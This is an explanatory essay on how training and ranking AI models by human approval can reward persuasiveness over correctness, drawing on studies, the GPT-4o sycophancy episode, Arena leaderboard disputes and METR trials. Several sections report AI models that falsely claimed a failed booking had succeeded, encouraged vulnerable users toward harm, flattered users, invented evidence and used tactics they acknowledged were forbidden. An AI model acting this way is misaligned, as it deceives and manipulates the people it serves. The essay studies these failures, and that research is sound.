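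Many companies also collect a simpler signal, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated feedback of this kind. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give a thumbs-down when told about it. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Carroll also helped to re-examine the work of Wen and colleagues, and he and his co-authors accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

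In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use, and some gave it positive feedback for encouraging them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, training produced a model that encouraged those users and gave the rest sensible advice. The model could tell them apart because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Such behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and the trained models often scored no worse than the originals on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

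Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how many real users would do the same. They admit that one of their scenarios, in which users enjoy the results of harmful advice and rate the chatbot higher for it, is unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give such feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

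On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

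OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI was trying to improve the model's default personality and focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

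A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights of two training signals can favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs data score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.14. At 60 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02. Neither signal has become worse, but training now favours the flattering answer, and more training strengthens that preference. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

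Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But if they had the same tastes as the users whose ratings were used to train the model, they were likely to approve of its flattery.

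Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, although sycophancy did not come up explicitly in this testing. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. In this case a few people's impressions were a better guide than the measurements, but the testers were experienced and spent a long time with the model, whereas a user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply.

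The episode is the best evidence that approval can mislead a developer in ordinary commercial work, since nobody designed it as an experiment. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how far approval rose or correctness fell. The flattery was blatant enough for the problem to become clear within days, but a model that had become more convincing about pensions or drug doses, without becoming more correct, might have stayed in use longer.

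### Training for warmth

A developer can also train a model directly to adopt a manner that people like, without using ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects accuracy. They had a language model rewrite replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites. They instructed the rewriting model to express empathy, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail the same. These instructions appear in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

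The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. The range given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above that average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

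Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the original models or better. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may also have differed in other ways.

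All the warm models except the smallest scored about the same as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. They seem to have kept their knowledge but become less willing to use it to contradict people. A developer who relied on such tests would have missed the change, much as OpenAI's offline evaluations failed to detect GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed that people found the new replies warmer. Their main experiment measured errors, but not whether users preferred the warm models or believed their mistakes, so it doesn't show that approval and correctness diverged. It does show that training for a pleasant manner, one way of pursuing approval, made the answers less accurate, even though the instructions were to keep the facts the same.

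### Training for persuasion

The extreme case is a model that developers train or select purely for its effect on people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Before and after the conversation, each participant rated their agreement with a set of statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

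They built a reward model from more than 56,000 conversations, this time to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. They used it for best-of-N selection, choosing among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made openly available Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

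Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. People seem to respond to evidence more than to psychological technique, which is encouraging. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked over 466,000 of the claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

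The false claims may not have been what persuaded participants. A model that tries to put 25 facts into a conversation may run out of true ones, and participants may have responded to the number of claims. They couldn't easily check those claims during a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. Political opinions also have no agreed correct answer, so a participant whose opinion moved ten points hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Even so, the study measured real people's opinions and checked the facts separately, which the simulated experiments could not do.

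*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) made false claims easier to identify by using records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model acted as the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence. Another acted as the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

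With a juror who began at 10 per cent, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the juror's probability of guilt by 49 points before training and by 86 after. Over the same training, invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more on tasks they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

Wei and colleagues looked at 42 tactics and found that logical argument was associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation and false information. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find. Some of the false claims may not have been deliberate. When the researchers later asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, the more heavily trained versions accepted more of them.

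Describing the forbidden tactics in the instructions, or first training the model on honest examples, reduced the use of those tactics at first, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued. Models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and used it anyway. Teaching the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at doing so but hardly changed how often they used the forbidden tactics.

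Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, reducing the number of these tactics by more than half, but it also limited the gain in persuasiveness. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by about 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent without a penalty, though the comparison is rough because the instructions differed. Adding honest examples written by a stronger model improved the balance between persuading the juror and avoiding forbidden tactics, particularly for the larger model. Pressure tactics were easier to remove than distortions of the facts.

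The same language model played the juror, identified the forbidden tactics to be penalized, and counted them afterwards. Training may therefore have removed only the tactics this model could detect. One tactic that training encouraged was telling the juror, "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a language model than on a person. Wei and colleagues showed that a reward for persuasion alone can teach a model to invent evidence, but a human jury might have been harder to convince.

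## Public leaderboards built on votes

A developer can select for persuasiveness without training on ratings by submitting several versions of a model to a public leaderboard and releasing the one voters like best. Most of the argument about this practice concerns Arena, whose founders chose votes because so many requests have no answer key. Arena has tried to remove the effect of voters' style preferences from its rankings, but it also lets developers test versions in private and sells evaluation services to the kind of company whose models it ranks.

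### From votes to ranks

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all of its visitors' votes together. Visitors can also declare a tie, which the basic formula doesn't allow for. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena handles ties by counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. Arena then converts the scores to the Elo scale that Wu and Aji used, and shifts them all by the same amount so that a chosen reference model has a fixed score.

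Small leads mean little on this scale. A model 10 points ahead of another should win about 51 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties, and one 100 points ahead should win about 64 per cent.

Arena also estimates how much each score could vary by chance. It draws many random samples from the votes, refits the scores to each sample and records how much they change. This gives every model a confidence interval, and a model's rank is one more than the number of rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with similar scores therefore often share a rank, as in August 2024, when five models tied for sixth.

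### Style control

A taste for long or heavily formatted answers raises some models' scores along with everything else that voters like. To estimate its effect, Arena adds the differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each *z* measures how much more of some feature answer A has than answer B, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. Arena estimates the weights and the models' scores, *s*, from the same votes, then ranks the models by *s* alone. This ranking estimates how the models would have done if the two answers in every pair had matched in length and formatting.

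*Does style matter?* (2024) is the original version of the post by Li and colleagues, published by LMSYS, the research group where Arena began. It gives the weights for length and three kinds of formatting.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
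| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's answer is one unit longer and the weight on length is 0.25. A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)), or about 56 per cent. This advantage is worth about 43 Elo points, so A could be about 43 points weaker than B and still win half the time by writing at that length.

LMSYS divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. It then normalises the result but doesn't explain how in the post, and a reader can't convert one unit of this measure into a number of words.

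Adding length to the formula shrinks the weights on formatting, with the weight on lists falling from 0.111 to 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a formula that ignores length attributes some of the effect of length to lists.

The correction moved several well-known models a long way in the overall ranking of August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
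|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Two small, cheap models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, had shared sixth place with much larger ones but fell well below them after the correction for length and formatting. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has the larger weight. How far a model moves depends on both the weight and how much its answers differ from its rivals', so Opus had probably been losing more votes for plain formatting than for brevity. On a subset of harder requests, the correction moved Opus from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini from 4th to 11th.

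### Tone, emojis and waiting time

In a later analysis, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to its measures of length and formatting. A Google model graded tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64 per cent of the time against neutral ones and 78 per cent against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54 per cent to 46, perhaps because some users ask the chatbot to insult them. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose.

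Those win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the best models are also cheerful, cheerful answers will win more often even among voters who don't care about tone. The regression estimates each model's strength along with the effect of tone, and a positive tone still had a strong advantage.

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, found similar preferences among a different group of users. Its *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes during ordinary chats. The site occasionally shows users a second answer from another model and asks them to choose, without saying which model wrote which. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won only 20 per cent of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Almost nine in ten of these users had a college degree, so the preference for longer answers isn't confined to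 people with little education.

Scale AI adjusts its rankings for answer length, formatting and loading time. With all these adjustments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign that the model was thinking harder.

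Arena has since used the same method on biases unrelated to writing. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

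### What the correction can't remove

Style control adjusts only for features that are measured, and Arena's published list doesn't include unjustified confidence. If extra length no longer raises a model's score, a developer can look for another feature that voters like and the formula leaves out.

The correction can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves. The weight on length comes partly from comparing cases where the same model wrote more or less than its rival. If the model wrote more when it had more of value to say, the weight includes some of that value.

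Scale's control for loading time shows how this could happen. Claude models with extended thinking, which work through a problem before answering, did better than the ordinary versions on difficult requests, but they also took longer. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. The correction is right if voters liked the wait itself, but if they liked the answers that the extra thinking produced, it penalises the model for the time it took to improve them.

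An experiment could isolate the effect of style by showing voters the same content in different styles, much as Wu and Aji did on a small scale with planted errors. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of this kind.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public in April 2025, but the version on Arena was a different, experimental model that Meta had tuned for conversation. Surge AI says that Meta tuned it specifically to dominate the leaderboard. When asked what time it was, the experimental model produced several bulleted options with bold text and emojis, and never answered the question.

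One silly reply can't show how often the model was wrong, and Surge chose the example to argue against Arena. But the model's rank fell under the control for tone and emojis, which suggests that its manner had won it votes. Adjusting for style also couldn't solve the problem that anyone who chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a different model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena did not guarantee that the models it ranked were the ones customers could use.

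### Choosing the best of many versions

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions of Llama 4 that Meta tested. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the unnamed models' replies about their identity. They found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard in the month before the release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. They also found ten from Google on the main leaderboard, and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions and publish the score of only one.

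Publishing only the highest score from several versions of a model inflates that score, even if the versions are identical. Each score is the model's true strength plus or minus some luck, and the standard error is the typical size of that luck. A single score has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being at least two standard errors too high. With 27 versions, the chance that at least one score is that much too high is 1 − 0.977^27, or a little under a half. On average, the highest of the 27 will be about two standard errors too high.

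Singh and colleagues ran a small test of this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly ±20 points. If these are the usual 95 per cent intervals, one standard error is about 10 points, and picking the best of 27 copies would add about 20 points to the score by chance.

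Arena replied that the intervals for the two copies overlap and that the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits such chance differences when it publishes only its highest score.

Arena argues more convincingly that the inflation doesn't last. Luck in the old votes has no effect on new ones, so the score moves back towards its true value as people keep voting. If Arena pools all the votes, the inflation halves once a model has received as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it. Arena calculated that the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to nothing. But newspapers and customers are most interested in a ranking when a model comes out, which is when the inflation is greatest.

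Arena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a score by more than 100 points, because the researchers themselves had chosen the spread of the versions' scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, though one of its summaries still gives 100 points for ten. The 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and Arena is right that the result depends almost entirely on this number. In another test on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with intervals that barely overlapped. This suggests that real versions can differ by more than luck would usually explain, but one pair isn't enough to estimate the spread.

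When versions really differ in their appeal, new votes won't remove the winner's advantage. Arena considers this good because the developer has found its best model and the public gets to use it. But voting picks out the version people like best, which may not be the most competent. In the earlier example where persuasiveness varied four times as much as competence, only a fifth of the gain from selecting on ratings was in competence. More votes would make the choice more reliable without changing that fraction.

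### The dispute over access and data

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of favouring large companies. Most of the lead researchers work at Cohere, which develops models that compete with those companies, and some had submitted models to Arena. The researchers said that only certain developers seemed to know they could test many versions at once. Arena answered that any developer may do so if there is capacity, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy did not say so clearly.

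A developer whose models appear often also learns more about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. On some days, a single model from one of these companies took part in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the highest share for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 per cent. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a free chatbot, but it gives the leading companies more information that can help them stay ahead.

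One dispute over the share of open models on the leaderboard arises from different definitions of "open". Arena objected to a claim that the share was 8.8 per cent and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent. In the current version of the study, fully open-source models account for 8.9 per cent of the data. Another 29.7 per cent is for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers don't publish everything needed to rebuild them. The two add up to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

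To find out whether Arena data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of the data. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data beat a rival model from Meta 23.5 per cent of the time. Making Arena data 70 per cent of the training mix raised the win rate to 49.9 per cent, but slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with an answer key, from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent.

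Arena replied that the experiment can't show a 112 per cent gain on Arena itself because no people voted in it. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of request. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at answering Arena's requests without knowing more.

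About 7 per cent of the requests that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January, so a developer with one month's requests can predict some of the next month's. This weakens Angelopoulos's claim that the ranking is impossible to overfit because new users bring new questions.

Arena's practice of retiring older models is a problem for its ranking formula, which can reliably predict results between models that have never been compared directly only if conditions stay the same. Conditions on Arena change. Russian requests, for instance, grew from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the old mix of requests, and its old results continue to affect the scores of its former opponents. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues changed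 the final order just by retiring one model halfway through. They counted 205 models that Arena had effectively stopped showing, although its public code listed only 47 as retired.

Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after release. Those later votes deal with luck, but not with selection for style. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish the score of every version a developer tests and set a public limit on the number, for example three at a time. Readers could then at least see how many versions the developer tried.

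### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, then refitted the scores without the most influential votes. This method can miss some ways to change a ranking, but the refitting confirms the changes it finds.

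Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved the second-placed model into first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4, and the deleted votes were the second-placed model's losses to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large influence because a result moves a model's score in proportion to how surprising it is. If the formula gives a model a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss lowers its score by about 19 times as much as a win would have raised it.

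| Data | Results deleted to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes were the worst possible pair to lose, and deleting two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The basketball figures show that this fragility arises whenever the two leaders are very close, even without careless judges, since basketball games aren't decided by votes. The reasonable conclusion is that the two previews of GPT-4 were effectively level, as a buyer would also infer from overlapping confidence intervals.

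MT-bench was the most robust of these rankings, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this was because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compared only six models, so the top two may simply have been further apart.

Deliberate interference is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. Huang and colleagues also cite a study in which replacing 10 per cent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

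### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI criticises Arena's voters more broadly. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

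Surge, which sells expert ratings, doesn't explain how it picked the 500 votes or who reviewed them, and it gives no evidence for its claim that voters skim for two seconds. The two examples are plain errors, but we can't infer from them how many of the other votes were errors.

Disagreement doesn't prove a mistake. Two people choosing at random would disagree half the time, so the 52 per cent disagreement rate implies that Arena's votes did not predict Surge's preferences. That could happen if the voters couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, or if most of the pairs were close or had no right answer and Surge's reviewers had different tastes. A fairer test of the voters would use only pairs in which one answer is demonstrably wrong and count how often the wrong one wins.

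### Automatic votes and a record of misconduct

Arena can now score a new model before enough people have voted on it. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates the launch of AutoEval, its automatic scoring system, to 30 July 2026. AutoEval takes real requests and answers from the site, runs a new model on the same requests, and uses a reward model to predict which answer voters would prefer. Arena then combines these predictions with human votes for other models in its usual ranking formula. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena labels the scores as automatic until enough people have voted.

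Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The automatic ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the human one, and it picked the higher-scoring of two models more than 90 per cent of the time when they were over 10 points apart. These results, which come from Arena's own test, show that the system reproduces voters' preferences well, presumably including their mistakes.

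Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. That would make it practical to compare many more candidates, so selection would be much stronger. The best of 27 candidates is about 2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2. Some of the extra gain would come from errors in the reward model, of the kind that Gao and colleagues studied. Later human votes would expose those errors, but not a candidate that had won by appealing to voters' own weaknesses.

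Elsewhere on its site, Arena has moved away from asking people what they like. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files an agent makes. Deciding what to count has been difficult. One score measured how well an agent fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September to reward getting tasks right the first time.

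On 8 October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which tracks agents' misconduct in real sessions. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", which includes falsely claiming to have finished a task. Votes are a poor way to catch such claims, because a user who believes them has good reason to be pleased. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

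### Who pays for the ranking

Arena began as a university project and is now a large business. In September 2025 it started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, said that its sales were running at more than $30 million a year and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers it worked with (LMArena, 2026). By June the rate had reached $100 million, according to Arena (2026). In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to UA.News, which cited a TechCrunch report.

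Arena sells services to the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. When it first raised money, it promised always to be neutral and open, and none of its critics has shown that a customer bought a higher rank. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay honest, because developers would gain little from a good score if the public stopped believing it.

According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Arena's revenue depends on how much testing its customers do, including the number of battles and votes they use. Arena therefore earns more when a developer tests 27 versions of a model than when it tests three. This gives Arena a financial incentive to help developers find the version that voters like best, even if it reports every result accurately.

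## Whether work that impresses evaluators also succeeds in use

Most people who vote on Arena judge an answer before they have used it for anything. A recipe, for example, can win a vote before anyone has cooked it. To find out whether such judgements predict results, researchers have to evaluate the same work before and after somebody has tried it. The second evaluation takes a lot of work, more than 4,000 hours for one set of 43 research ideas.

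### Research ideas before and after the experiments

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas alongside an AI system's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight reviewers scored the papers and the code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

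Participants named the topics they preferred, and the team randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. If participants had chosen their own ideas, the best researchers might have taken the most promising ones, and the scores would have reflected the researchers' skill as well as the quality of the ideas. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in skill between the two groups. Participants could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Reviewers found the two groups' papers about equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good, so careless work on the AI's ideas is an unlikely explanation for what happened to the scores.

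| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. Reviewers may be harder on a finished paper than on a proposal, which should lower both scores. The 1.35-point difference between the two drops is an estimate of how much the first reviews overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, and it is too large to attribute to chance.

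The human ideas scored higher on all four measures after the experiments, but with only 43 ideas the differences could be luck, so it doesn't follow that the human ideas were better. Several of the differences become statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but the four or five reviews of a paper all judge the same idea, so they aren't independent evidence about whether humans or the AI had better ideas. The study covered only ideas about prompting language models, and the AI's ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The final scores are still human ratings, although these reviewers could see whether the method had worked.

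The first reviewers had to guess, and some said their scores assumed the experiments would succeed. They also gave credit for plans that nobody could afford to carry out. One of the AI's ideas called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Another impressed a reviewer because it promised to have native speakers judge the results, but the participant who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer called this a weakness. Participants replaced human evaluations in this way for six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

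There is no sign that reviewers could tell which ideas within either group would turn out better. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation for the human ideas could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The human ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed, which suggests that reviewers were about right on average for that group, even though they could not tell which of its ideas would succeed.

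### Developers' sense of their own speed

Software developers who use AI tools can judge them from hours of their own work, which ought to be better evidence than a proposal. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate those judgements are. They work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for that task. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

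The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 per cent. The developers logged their own times, so the logs may contain errors, but wishful thinking would have made the tasks done with AI look faster.

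The same developers predicted fairly well how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. They had finished many similar tasks and seen how long each one took. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, so never sees the comparison needed to estimate AI's effect.

Screen recordings suggest that the time went into writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. These took up a larger share of developers' time with AI, while writing code and looking things up took a smaller share. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues note that retention of Cursor was high. The developers may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. Easier work is a benefit, but an employer who bought the tool to finish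 projects sooner would have been wrong to take the developers' enthusiasm as evidence that it worked.

METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18 per cent less time when AI was allowed (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). AI therefore probably now saves developers time rather than adding to it, though both intervals include no effect.

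METR calls the new data very weak evidence of how much AI now helps. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the missing people and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, which would make the true time saving larger than the new data suggest. This is plausible, but it relies partly on developers' own sense of where AI helps, which the first trial gave reason to doubt.

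The sixteen developers' mistake about their own speed matters more here than how much time AI saved. A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved her 20 per cent of her time would have been badly wrong in the spring. If she was typical of the ten who returned, she would have been about right by the end of the year, even though her judgement had not improved. Nobody knows whether real developers' beliefs have become more accurate. METR says that, as far as it knows, only the 2025 trial has compared belief and measurement in the same people.

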